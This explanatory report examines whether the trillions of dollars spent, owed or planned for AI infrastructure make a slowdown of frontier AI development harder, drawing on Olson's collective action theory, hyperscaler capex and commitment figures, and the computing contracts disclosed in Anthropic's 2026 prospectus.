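# Invested capital and financial exposure as obstacles to slowing frontier AI development

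## Why would money already invested make it harder to slow AI down?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, do most of this work. They train each new model on tens of thousands of specialised chips, then run it for users (inference). Both need data centres, and investors, lenders and cloud companies have now spent or promised trillions of dollars on chips, buildings and power.

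In 2026 calls to slow frontier AI development spread from open letters to the companies themselves. In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him. A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the pace of frontier development; a pause is a slowdown in which some activity stops for a time.

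The money is a common reason for doubting that much will come of this. Amodei himself, in an essay of January 2026, described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a "trap", according to Quartz. Stated loosely, the worry sounds obvious. Spelled out, it is a chain of four claims:

1. Investors and developers expect AI to improve quickly, and this expectation leads them to invest.
2. The investment creates people who lose if progress slows.
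3. Those people press companies and governments not to slow it.
4. The pressure works: companies and governments slow down less than they otherwise would.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. For example, shareholders might lose a great deal and do nothing about it, or companies might lobby hard and still lose the vote.

Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, describes AI as a loop in which finance pays for infrastructure, which makes more capable systems possible, and those systems may or may not raise productivity. Expectations about productivity then determine how much more finance arrives. If this account is right, a slowdown threatens future funding as well as returns on money already invested. Herrera offers the loop as a conceptual framework and does not test it.

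### Sunk cost, committed spending and share value

"The money" lumps together three things that react very differently to a slowdown.

A sunk cost is money that has been spent and can't be recovered. Spending on last year's training runs is entirely sunk, but spending on a data centre is only partly sunk because its owner can resell some of the chips and keep the land.

Committed spending is money a company owes under contract but has not yet paid. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) cites a Financial Times count of nearly $1.5 trillion in purchase commitments at six hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, chiefly Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta), plus a similar amount in lease obligations.

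Share value is what buyers would pay today for a claim on a company's future profits, so unlike invested capital, it need not have been spent on AI. For AI companies, much of that price depends on growth that has not happened yet. Anthony Saglimbene, a strategist at the investment firm Ameriprise, warned in NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk* that a slowdown "would reset the profit expectations for the entire ecosystem."

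If a credible slowdown were announced tomorrow, the sunk costs would not change and payments under existing contracts would still fall due. Share prices could fall within minutes, before anyone had cancelled an order.

### Why sunk cost alone is no reason to go on

Suppose a developer has already spent S on a project, would have to spend a further C to finish it, and expects revenue R from the finished project. If the developer finishes, the net result is R − C − S. If it stops, the result is −S. The difference is R − C, which doesn't depend on S. A rational developer therefore finishes when the expected revenue exceeds the remaining cost, however large S is.

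People often break this rule, a mistake known as the sunk-cost fallacy. Managers who championed a project, for example, hate to write it off. But the argument doesn't depend on people making this mistake, because past investment can also change present decisions in three rational ways.

**Built capacity is cheap to keep using.** A hypothetical data centre costs $10 billion to build, lasts five years, earns $3.5 billion a year and costs $1 billion a year to run. Ignoring interest, the owner expects $12.5 billion after running costs, for a profit of $2.5 billion. A law that forbids the project before construction starts costs the owner that $2.5 billion, but the same law the day after opening costs $12.5 billion, because the construction money is already spent. The owner then has five times as much at stake in fighting the law. If revenue fell to $1.5 billion a year, nobody would build a data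 centre like this, but an owner who already had one would keep it running.

This is a reason to keep the chips busy, though not necessarily with training. If the law bars only the training of bigger models and the same chips can earn $3 billion a year by serving customers, the owner loses half a billion dollars a year rather than all the income from the chips. Training may even be the less lucrative use in the short run. Parkiet's *Siedem firm technologicznych zainwestuje 9 bln USD w infrastrukturę AI* reports an estimate by the broker Meritz Securities that OpenAI gave up at least $1.21 billion of inference revenue by devoting chips to training its GPT-6 Astra model for about ten weeks. The figure is for revenue and excludes whatever the new model later earns.

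**Contracts must be paid anyway.** Some computing contracts are take-or-pay, meaning that the customer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. A developer that rents chips by the hour saves money by pausing a training run, but one with a take-or-pay contract saves almost nothing, so its next run looks nearly free. The contract payment drops out of the arithmetic above, just as S did.

Unlike sunk costs, however, committed spending still has to be paid, and it can bankrupt a company, particularly one that was counting on investors to supply the cash. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an article about countries' access to frontier AI, calls the laboratories "commercially fragile" because their borrowing far exceeds their earnings, which leaves them dependent on continued market confidence. If investors take a slowdown as bad news, large spending commitments give a developer an additional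 motive to avoid one.

**Slowing AI down would hurt a few people and benefit many.** This creates the last obstacle, which is political, and the standard account of it is sixty years old.

### Olson's argument about who organises

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a large group will not necessarily act on a shared interest, and that a larger group will not necessarily carry more weight. He wrote that rational, self-interested people in a large group "will not act to achieve their common or group interests", even when they all agree on the goal, unless someone compels them or offers them a separate reward for taking part.

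A lower tariff or cleaner air benefits everyone in the group, including those who did nothing to get it. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, a dictionary article restating the theory, explains how each member's share of the benefit shrinks as the group grows. If two identical firms would gain from a subsidy, each collects half of whatever its own lobbying achieves. With ten members the share is a tenth, and with a million it is a millionth. When there are only two firms, lobbying can cover its own cost, and each firm can see what the other is doing and bargain over it. In a group of a million, one person's effort makes no difference that the person could notice, so it is sensible not to contribute. Where members differ in size, the one with the most at stake may pay for the whole effort while the rest benefit without contributing.

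Olson used this to explain why business lobbies so effectively in a democracy where business people are a small minority. Most industries contain few firms. Of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Consumers and taxpayers number in the millions, and Olson observed in a later article that most consumers in every major country belong to no organisation that works mainly for them. George Stigler made the related argument that large companies can get their own priorities put first in regulation because voters' interests are diffuse, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) discusses in connection with AI rules.

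AI fits this pattern. If slower development lowers the risk of a catastrophe, everybody benefits, including people not yet born, and none of them can be charged for it. The losses would fall first on a few companies. According to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, 20 companies, most of them part of the AI trade, produced nearly three-quarters of the S&P 500's rise since late 2022. That group is about the size of one of Olson's metal-products associations.

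The fit is imperfect because many of the people who would lose money in a slowdown are also dispersed. Someone whose pension is in an index fund has no more reason to lobby for Nvidia's share price than to lobby against AI risk. If governments protect these savers, it is because they fear a crash, not because the savers organised.

Olson himself raised the other complication. He thought that particular industries had disproportionate power over matters of particular importance to themselves, such as a tax loophole or a tariff, which nobody else is watching. But he thought business as a whole had no special advantage on questions that divide the entire nation, because there it meets organised labour and other large organised groups. He noted that some people regarded the support of the National Association of Manufacturers, a large American business lobby, as the "kiss of death" for a cause.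 An industry usually wins on matters like the wording of an exemption in a reporting rule, but a national limit on AI development might well divide the nation, and on Olson's view business would then have no special advantage.

Data centres show how quickly the public can mobilise over an issue. Axios reported in August 2026 that voters were in revolt against them over electricity bills, water use and the fear of losing jobs, and that candidates of both parties were competing to restrict them. In a June poll by Echelon Insights, only 27% of voters would support one in their community, fewer than would support a nuclear power plant. This opposition is consistent with a careful reading of Olson's theory, though a crude reading would have predicted a quiet public. A data centre places concentrated burdens on the people who live near it, and a town is a much smaller group than a nation. The risks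 of frontier models are not concentrated on a local group in this way, so the success of local campaigns is weak evidence that a public movement would form around the models themselves.

### Four kinds of slowdown

"Slowing AI down" can mean at least four different acts, and the bill for each goes to different people.

If one company delays a model, the company and its owners bear nearly all of the cost. Its contracts remain in force, and its rivals may take its customers. Chipmakers and data-centre landlords are barely affected, because other customers keep buying. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing view among the industry's leaders that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

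If companies agree on a pace, none of the participants loses ground to the others, and the losses fall instead on suppliers and on shareholders across the sector. Invesco's *Are we slowing down AI progress?* names improving models and growing adoption as the two main sources of demand for computing, and says that a slowdown would threaten one of them. Companies outside the agreement, including Chinese ones, would gain. By Olson's logic, having few companies makes an industry good at lobbying, but it also makes such an agreement easier to reach.

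*The state caps training.* A government, or several under a treaty, forbids training runs above some amount of computation. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a proposal for such a cap that would also gather large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research that undermines the cap, but would let companies keep running their existing models. Developers whose valuations depend on the next model would lose most, along with the companies that sell chips for training it. A cloud company that earns its money from inference would lose much less.

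New York has put a temporary moratorium on large new data centres, according to Axios' *Data center investors are overlooking the political risks* (2026). Limits like this hurt site developers, builders, equipment makers and AI companies short of capacity, but training on existing chips continues. Owners of finished data centres might even profit, since scarcity lets them charge more, so some existing investors might favour the limit. Fortune (2026) put the projects blocked so far at 8% to 20% of one year's capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) and judged that the hyperscalers could absorb the losses.

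A finding about one of these may not apply to another. For example, evidence that a company cannot afford to stop alone does little to show whether it would resist a cap that also stopped its rivals.

### How strongly people have put the claim

*The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they came to want to. Most of the reasons are technical: chips could spread too widely to track, or better algorithms could make small clusters dangerous. The financial reasons concern political feasibility. Barnett expects large investments to be made on the assumption that AI progress will continue, as is already the case with data-centre construction, and lists this as part of society's growing dependence on AI. Barnett also expects AI companies to gain power and lobby against restraint.

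The paper rates societal dependence as difficult to reverse and company influence as reversible, though these ratings are Barnett's judgements rather than measurements. A government can curb a lobby more easily than it can unwind an economy built on the assumption the lobby was defending. Barnett adds that a regime that allows inference to continue would lower the cost of restraint.

Money is also only part of Barnett's explanation for the lobbying. Barnett writes that the leaders of AI companies reached their positions by believing in the upside of advanced AI, and that they see enormous personal reward in continuing. They might resist a slowdown even if they had no outside investors.

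In *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on who has the authority to stop an AI system, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that the capital behind AI companies "bets on speed" and prevents them from slowing down. The part already built "cannot be taken back", and the rest is "priced on the ...".

That passage covers two of the three kinds of money, and only one of them supports its conclusion. The money spent on what is already built cannot be recovered, but a sunk cost alone gives an owner no reason to continue. The value of the rest depends on speed, which does give shareholders a reason to object to a slowdown. But the paper does not explain how this would make slowing down harder, whether because investors would vote out a chief executive who paused, lenders would call in loans, or new funding would stop. Its survey of fifty older accountability mechanisms, from referees to bank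 supervisors, does not address the question.

The literature on infrastructure distinguishes path dependence from lock-in. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, uses "path dependence" for past choices that make some later options more expensive, and "lock-in" for past choices that make those options unavailable. Barnett's argument about investment mostly describes path dependence. Rosenbacke and colleagues claim something close to lock-in. Their claim needs far more evidence, and a single well-documented slowdown by a heavily invested company would weaken it.

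Neither paper tests its claim, and the links need different evidence. To show that expectations lead to investment, a study would need signs that investors paid for future models and not just for capacity to meet present demand. Contracts, balance sheets and share prices could help show whether that investment creates people who would lose from a slowdown. Investors already disagree about whether a slowdown would cause such losses. Invesco expects any slowdown scare to affect the investment boom only briefly, and GlobalCapital's *Dreams of an AI slowdown won't keep the bond market safe* argues that slower frontier development is unlikely to reduce capital spending, because adoption would keep growing.

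If those who would lose money from a slowdown push against it, their efforts should show up in lobbying records, campaign donations and shareholder demands. The evidence would be strongest if the most exposed companies pushed hardest. Whether this pressure works is harder to establish, because other forces also discourage slowing down. A laboratory that refuses to pause may be afraid of its competitors, as Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves say, and a government may be afraid of China. Either might act the same way even if the data centres had cost nothing. Testing whether the money matters would require cases where the financial stakes differ but the rivalry does not, or where a company or state with a great deal to lose slowed down anyway.

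## How much has been committed, and did expectations of fast progress drive it?

In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Meta spent $496.7 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets, according to a Turkish tally of their accounts, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. That was nearly all of the $498 billion in cash their businesses generated over those months. A year earlier, they had spent $257.4 billion and had $144.3 billion left over. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts over $515 billion for the same months of 2026, probably because his figure includes finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases.

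Payments still to come are roughly six times larger. At the end of October, Capital's *Giganții tehnologici au angajat peste 3.000 de miliarde de dolari*, which credits Bloomberg, put the contractual commitments of these four companies and Oracle, a software company and large cloud provider, at $3.2 trillion. In September, the Bloomberg story carried by NDTV had put the commitments of the four hyperscalers alone at almost $2.4 trillion. Adding Oracle probably explains part of the difference, and new contracts explain another part. For example, Alphabet's purchase commitments were $811 billion at the end of June, according to iFeng's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal analysis. Three months later they were $924 billion.

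Some of the $3.2 trillion has little to do with AI. Meta's commitments include parts for consumer gadgets, and Alphabet's and Amazon's include content licences. The total also leaves out debt and some leases that have already begun.

Debt is harder to measure. The Greek news site enikos.gr reported in October that companies in the AI build-out had borrowed almost $850 billion in 2026 and owed over $3 trillion in total, but the group is very broad. The four hyperscalers borrowed $214 billion, Oracle $25 billion, and SoftBank and SpaceX $91 billion between them. Chipmakers and their suppliers borrowed $84 billion. Neoclouds, the smaller and often heavily indebted companies that rent out AI chips, borrowed $57 billion. Special purpose vehicles (SPVs), separate legal entities that own and borrow against a single project to keep the debt off the sponsor's balance sheet, borrowed $79 billion. Makers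 of data-centre equipment and American electricity utilities borrowed the remaining $300 billion or so, and the utilities would need to borrow for power lines and plants even without AI. The $3 trillion seems to be all of these companies' debt, including loans from before the boom.

LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that the four hyperscalers and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in nine months, close to the $239 billion that enikos.gr gives for all their borrowing.

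OpenAI's computing deals are partly contracts and partly plans. Sarah Myers West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, listed them for a US Senate committee in June. Her *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* puts the total at over $1 trillion. Four of the deals have stated prices, which add up to $610 billion: $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft, $38 billion with Amazon and $22 billion with the neocloud CoreWeave. Others are looser, such as a "strategic partnership" to install 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. How much OpenAI would owe if it cancelled depends on the terms of each contract.

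Companies can revise their spending plans much more easily. In January the four hyperscalers' guidance for 2026 came to over $640 billion, and they have since raised it by roughly $90 billion. Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Amazon has promised only to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. The bank JPMorgan Chase expects about $5.5 trillion of AI capex by 2030, three-quarters of it paid for with debt. IT-Online's *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026) reports a similar figure from the research firm Gartner.

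| Status | What the figure covers | Amount | Period or date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spent | Capex of the four hyperscalers | $257.4 billion | January–September 2025 | *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar!* |
| Spent | Capex of the four hyperscalers | $496.7 billion | January–September 2026 | *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar!* |
| Owed under contract | Leases not yet begun, hyperscalers and Oracle | $1.3 trillion | End of October 2026 | Capital |
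| Owed under contract | Equipment, energy and other purchases, same five companies | $1.9 trillion | End of October 2026 (June for Microsoft) | Capital |
| Owed under contract | Leases, energy and other commitments, four hyperscalers | Almost $2.4 trillion | September 2026 | NDTV |
| Owed to lenders | New borrowing by AI-related companies and utilities | Almost $850 billion | 2026, to October | enikos.gr |
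| Owed to lenders | All debt of the same companies | Over $3 trillion | October 2026 | enikos.gr |
| Part contract, part plan | OpenAI's computing deals | Over $1 trillion | June 2026 | Myers West |
| Planned | Capex of the four hyperscalers, all of 2026 | $720–740 billion | October 2026 | Fitzgerald |
| Forecast | Capex of the four hyperscalers, 2027 | Over $1 trillion | September 2026 | NDTV |
| Forecast | AI infrastructure, whole industry, 2027–2030 | $6 trillion | October 2026 | IT-Online |

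### Why the totals overlap

Adding these amounts together would give a spectacular number and a meaningless one, because the same data centre can appear in several rows.

Meta's Sopaipilla project, described by enikos.gr, shows how the same spending can be counted in more than one total. The project consists of ten data centres in El Paso, Texas, on a site owned by a special-purpose vehicle called Wurldwide. Meta holds 20% of Wurldwide, and the asset manager BlackRock holds the rest. In August Wurldwide borrowed $13 billion to build, and Meta agreed to rent the buildings for 20 years. The $13 billion counts as debt, and the rent that will repay it counts as a lease commitment of Meta's. If Meta fills the buildings with its own chips, the order counts as a purchase commitment until the chips arrive and as capex afterwards. If Meta sells a bond to pay for the chips, their cost also appears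 in the debt total.

Totals also overlap between companies. To provide the computing in its $300 billion deal with OpenAI, Oracle must itself lease, buy or borrow, so the two companies' commitments cover many of the same machines. Some of the $1.9 trillion in purchase commitments will be counted again in the capex forecast for 2027.

Contracts matter more than plans to whether a company can slow down, because it can't simply cut them. But even the contractual total depends on what counts as a commitment. Meta's first lease on Hyperion, its huge data centre in Louisiana, commits it to about $12.3 billion over four years from 2029, with options to extend to 20 years. Meta has also promised to cover bondholders' losses if it leaves early, but iFeng reports that Meta records no liability for this promise because it considers payment unlikely.

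### What the buyers said about timing

There is good evidence that short timelines, the expectation that transformative AI will arrive within a few years, led Meta to make its commitments. In September 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but he thought it riskier to build for superintelligence (AI that outperforms human intelligence) in five years and find that it was possible in three (Fortune, 2025). A month later he told investors on a call that the company should build early to be ready for "the most optimistic cases" (Meta, 2025).

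He also told them that if those cases failed to arrive, Meta would use the extra computing to improve its existing business, which could already make profitable use of much more than it had. At worst, it would slow construction for a while, until it needed all the capacity it owned. On this account, a mistake about timing would be expensive for Meta but would not threaten it. Slowing construction has since become a less comfortable fallback, because Meta now has over $800 billion of commitments. Just under half is for data-centre leases that have not begun, with payments spread over as much as 30 years.

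Anthropic has less room for error. Amodei explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two, so Anthropic had to decide well in advance how much computing to order for 2027. Its revenue was then about $10 billion a year and growing tenfold annually. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion a year by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and Anthropic could order a trillion dollars a year of computing to match.

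But if the growth came one year late, Anthropic would owe $1 trillion a year with revenue of $100 billion. If revenue grew fivefold each year instead of tenfold, it would be $250 billion. Amodei said that even revenue of $800 billion would leave the company bankrupt, with "no hedge on earth" to save it. So he ordered much less, accepting that Anthropic might run short of computing power if demand kept growing at the old rate.

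He did this while having a hunch that AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within one or two years. He was much less sure how long the revenue would take to follow, and thought it could be one or two years, or possibly five. His expectations about the technology gave him a reason to buy computing, but his doubts about the timing of revenue limited how much he bought.

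His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that anyone who really expects a country of geniuses should want the biggest data centre they can get, and that buying less suggests longer timelines. Amodei replied that a company can be right about the technology, wrong by a year about the date, and still go bankrupt. That seems correct, because a fixed bill makes it dangerous to buy too early, however confident the buyer is.

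Amodei did think the industry as a whole was building for fast progress. He guessed that it would add 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing in 2026 and triple the amount each year, reaching about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At his price of $10–15 billion per gigawatt per year, that comes to $3–4.5 trillion annually. The hyperscalers' capital spending is growing, but it isn't tripling each year. It rose 93% in the first nine months of 2026, and $1 trillion in 2027 would be a rise of about 37%. The mismatch is only suggestive, because Amodei was estimating in his head and counting gigawatts rather than dollars.

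Amazon gives a different reason for its spending, which is the expected growth of its cloud business. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that the business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. He said that spreading the investment over 25 years might be more convenient, but that the opportunity was not arriving that slowly. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence by either Amazon or Google that quarter. This is weak evidence about what their executives privately believe, since shareholders want to hear about revenue. Myers West thinks that beliefs about AI did matter across the industry. She attributes the turn to debt-funded construction partly to market concentration and partly to a perceived race to build artificial general intelligence.

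### How much does present demand explain?

Current demand explains quite a lot of this year's spending, since a cloud company with customers waiting would build data centres whatever it thought about superintelligence. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48%, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, had said in July that demand exceeded supply there too, despite three years of adding capacity, CFO Dive reported. Use of AI models has also grown a lot, with Google's processing almost 32 billion tokens (fragments of text) a minute, four times as many as a year earlier, according to Ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*.

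Today's shortage is a poor explanation for a lease that starts in 2029, though. Long contracts depend on a forecast. Companies also have a reason to sign them that doesn't depend on any view about AI timelines. iFeng notes that they sign far ahead to reserve their suppliers' capacity, as buyers would in any market where chips are scarce.

More importantly, demand itself partly reflects expectations, because some of the cloud companies' largest customers are AI developers, who rent computing partly to train their next models and pay for some of it with investors' money. OpenAI's agreement to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft is demand from Microsoft's point of view, but it is also OpenAI's bet on its own future revenue. Myers West warns that such deals increasingly depend on the projected revenue of a handful of developers. According to Mint, the Bank for International Settlements,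 which serves the world's central banks, called a significant portion of AI financing "self-referencing".

Revenue has also shown some weakness. Mint cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $20 billion below what the company had signalled, and says Anthropic's quarterly sales growth had slowed. Myers West adds that developers sell their models below cost, so low prices may explain some of the shortage. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, and its chief operating officer then said the cost was getting harder to justify.

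### Gartner's estimate and the price of delay

Gartner estimated in October that owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion of total revenue through 2030 to cover announced capital spending, financing costs and a 12% return. It assumes that 12% is the hurdle rate, the lowest return investors will accept. Gartner forecasts that the owners will get at most $3.6 trillion, or 42% of what they need.

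Accepting a lower return would not close the gap, because capex alone is more than twice the forecast revenue. Gartner puts capex for 2025 to 2030 at $7.5 trillion, according to UA.News' *Gartner forecasts $4.9 trillion AI investment gap by 2030*. But stopping the comparison at 2030 overstates the gap, since a data centre that opens in 2029 will earn most of its revenue after that year. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years and its data centres between seven and 40. Gartner says owners might reach the 12% return at the end of 2032 at the earliest.

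The estimate also doesn't imply that AI is useless. Part of the shortfall arises because Gartner expects more than half of AI revenue to go to companies that own little infrastructure, such as those selling applications. The forecast also covers revenue from AI products, so it may miss what Meta gains when AI improves its advertising.

The estimate does show that timing matters a great deal at a 12% hurdle rate. Money that arrives t years from now is worth 1/1.12ᵗ of its face value today, so delaying a stream of income by two years multiplies its present value by 1/1.12², or about 0.80. Suppose a project costs $10 billion today and its income, after running costs, has a present value of $11 billion. It exceeds the hurdle by $1 billion. If the same income starts two years late, it is worth $8.8 billion and the project falls short by $1.2 billion. Even a one-year delay leaves it slightly short.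 To meet the hurdle despite a two-year delay, the project would have needed income worth at least 25% more than its cost on the original schedule.

How much value is lost to a delay depends on the annual return a company requires. At 6%, a two-year delay reduces the present value of the payoff by 11%. At 15%, roughly what CoreWeave's bonds were yielding in October, the reduction is 24%.

This calculation understates the loss on chips because it assumes that their income is only delayed. If a server lasts six years and earns nothing for the first two, that income is lost. With equal income in each year and a 12% discount rate, the remaining four years are worth only 59% of the original six. In practice the loss would be smaller, because the owner would find some other use for the server. Buildings also outlast the chips inside them. In Gartner's scenario, where companies keep investing at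 their current pace, many owners would miss the hurdle even without a slowdown.

### Do the commitments depend on faster AI, or just on useful AI?

If models stopped improving at the end of 2026 and companies kept adopting existing ones, most of the capacity the hyperscalers have already built would probably still find customers, since many are waiting now. The contracts for later years would be in more doubt because they depend on very fast revenue growth, and Gartner doubts that growth will be fast enough even with building at full pace. At a 12% hurdle rate, finding uses for the capacity eventually would not be enough to justify the investment.

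But revenue can grow quickly without rapid progress at the frontier. Growth of 40% a year at Amazon could come from businesses moving existing work onto existing models, and a slowdown that left those models running would not stop that. Meta's plans depend on some further progress. It says its Muse models are expensive to run, and it counts on making them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. That requires research, though perhaps not the kind that a cap on training larger models would forbid.

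The developers depend most directly on progress. Amodei said that a company that served only its current models and never trained another would fall behind and lose its customers. This is a reason not to stop alone, but a much weaker one if rivals have to stop too. Even then, a developer that signed contracts expecting its next model to bring in far more revenue might struggle to pay for them. OpenAI owes $550 billion of its contract commitments to Oracle and Microsoft, so some of the cloud companies' apparently ordinary demand also depends on frontier progress.

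## What would a slowdown cost a developer with fixed computing contracts?

Anthropic's contracts are unusually easy to examine because the company sold shares to the public in November 2026. Before selling shares to the public, an American company must publish a prospectus, called a Form S-1, that sets out its finances, obligations and risks. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the regulator on 26 October and amended it with newer figures on 2 and 10 November.

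Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh responsible AI development and the interests of the people it affects alongside shareholders' profits. Its seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial stake can elect most of the board. The directors therefore have legal room to accept a costly pause, and outside shareholders would struggle to remove them for it, but suppliers would still expect payment under their contracts.

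### What Anthropic owes, and to whom

By the second amendment, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). It must pay $70.7 billion of this in the year to September 2027. About half is due by the end of 2030, as Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports, and the payments run until 2045.

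Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, a rate of about $68 billion a year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). If sales stopped growing now, the next year's computing payments would use up all of its revenue, leaving nothing for salaries.

Anthropic's payments through 2030 average a little over $100 billion a year, still well below the trillion dollars a year that Amodei said in February could bankrupt the company. But Anthropic depends on growth to make these payments. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly", it wrote in a passage quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

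The table below is based on Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which lists the deals named in the October filing. SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's AI business, Nscale and Lambda are cloud providers that specialize in AI, and TPUs are Google's AI chips, which Broadcom supplies.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases, starting in 2026 and 2027 | Only after a default |
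| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026–July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026–April 2036 | Only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026–May 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
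| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | After a serious breach or missed delivery and availability targets |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | After a serious breach or missed delivery, or, for $34.9 billion, if Lambda cannot secure its site |
| AMD | Over $20 billion expected, no fixed sum | First capacity in 2027 | Only if AMD seriously breaches the contract |
| Google and other TPU suppliers | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Delivery in 2028–2031 | Not stated; payment depends on delivery |

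These deals total $782 billion to $807 billion. Other totals in the press are much lower, and most of the difference comes from contracts that Anthropic could cancel or has only planned.

The lowest figure is $417 billion. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, this is the minimum Anthropic has agreed since late 2025 to pay whatever happens to its business, and cancellable and planned contracts could nearly double it. The figure is close to the $431 billion that Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for in the table. Most of the rest of the table's total is the SpaceXAI deal, which Anthropic can cancel, and the TPUs reserved for 2028 to 2031. But about $86 billion is for Nscale and Lambda, whose contracts are hard to leave, so cancellability doesn't fully explain why the $417 billion figure is lower than the table's total.

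Reuters reported a third total, $518 billion, from an earlier confidential draft. CNA published the story as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be*, with a figure for each of the six partners. The same four suppliers account for $414 billion of the total, which matches Anthropic's statement that about 80% of it was either non-cancellable or payable regardless of usage.

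The $900.9 billion in the November amendment is larger than all of these, even though it leaves out $150–175 billion of deals without fixed dollar amounts. No deal in the table with a stated end runs past 2036, so the payments due as late as 2045 must come from other contracts, probably long leases on data centres. Anthropic has begun leasing capacity through partners who provide the land, power and operations, a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026).

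### Which payments could a pause avoid?

The Amazon contract is take-or-pay. If Anthropic has spent less than $110 billion by April 2036, it must pay Amazon the difference, as Mint's *Explained* describes. The Google contract has a similar term. Anthropic wrote in the draft, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference."

A six-week pause costs a developer less if its contract sets a minimum over ten years rather than for each month. Six weeks is only about 1% of ten years, so the developer could use more computing later and still reach the minimum. If the contract also sets yearly minimums or reserves particular machines, the developer loses whatever it didn't use. Equipment leases like Broadcom's are the least flexible, since the developer owes rent on specific machines whether or not they are running.

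How much a developer would save by pausing depends on its computing contracts, as Anthropic's recent accounts illustrate. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent about $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure and made a small operating loss. Lucas Wyland Walter, co-founder of the tax-software company CoinLedger, told Observer that a 7% cut in the computing bill would have erased the loss. If Anthropic had rented all its computing by the hour and used two-thirds of it for training and research, pausing that work for six weeks would have cut the nine-month bill by about 10%, enough to produce an operating profit provided it lost no customers. With fixed contracts, the same pause would have saved almost nothing.

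Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI is the large exception. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). From early 2027, Anthropic can end the contract with 90 days' notice, so leaving would cost roughly $9 billion in rent over that period.

Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI, which it can cancel, accounts for 22% of the money in its five largest priced deals but a larger share of their annual cost, because the contract is much shorter than the others. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five deals will cost about $103 billion a year once the capacity is delivered, and $37 billion of that, or 36%, goes to SpaceXAI. Anthropic could therefore cut more than a third of that annual cost within three months of deciding to.

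SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), says that its May agreements with Anthropic "may be terminated by either party upon 90 days' notice". The right to terminate would help Anthropic in a long slowdown but not in a six-week pause, which would end before the notice expired. SpaceX has the same right, and if Anthropic gave up the capacity during a pause, it might not get it back.

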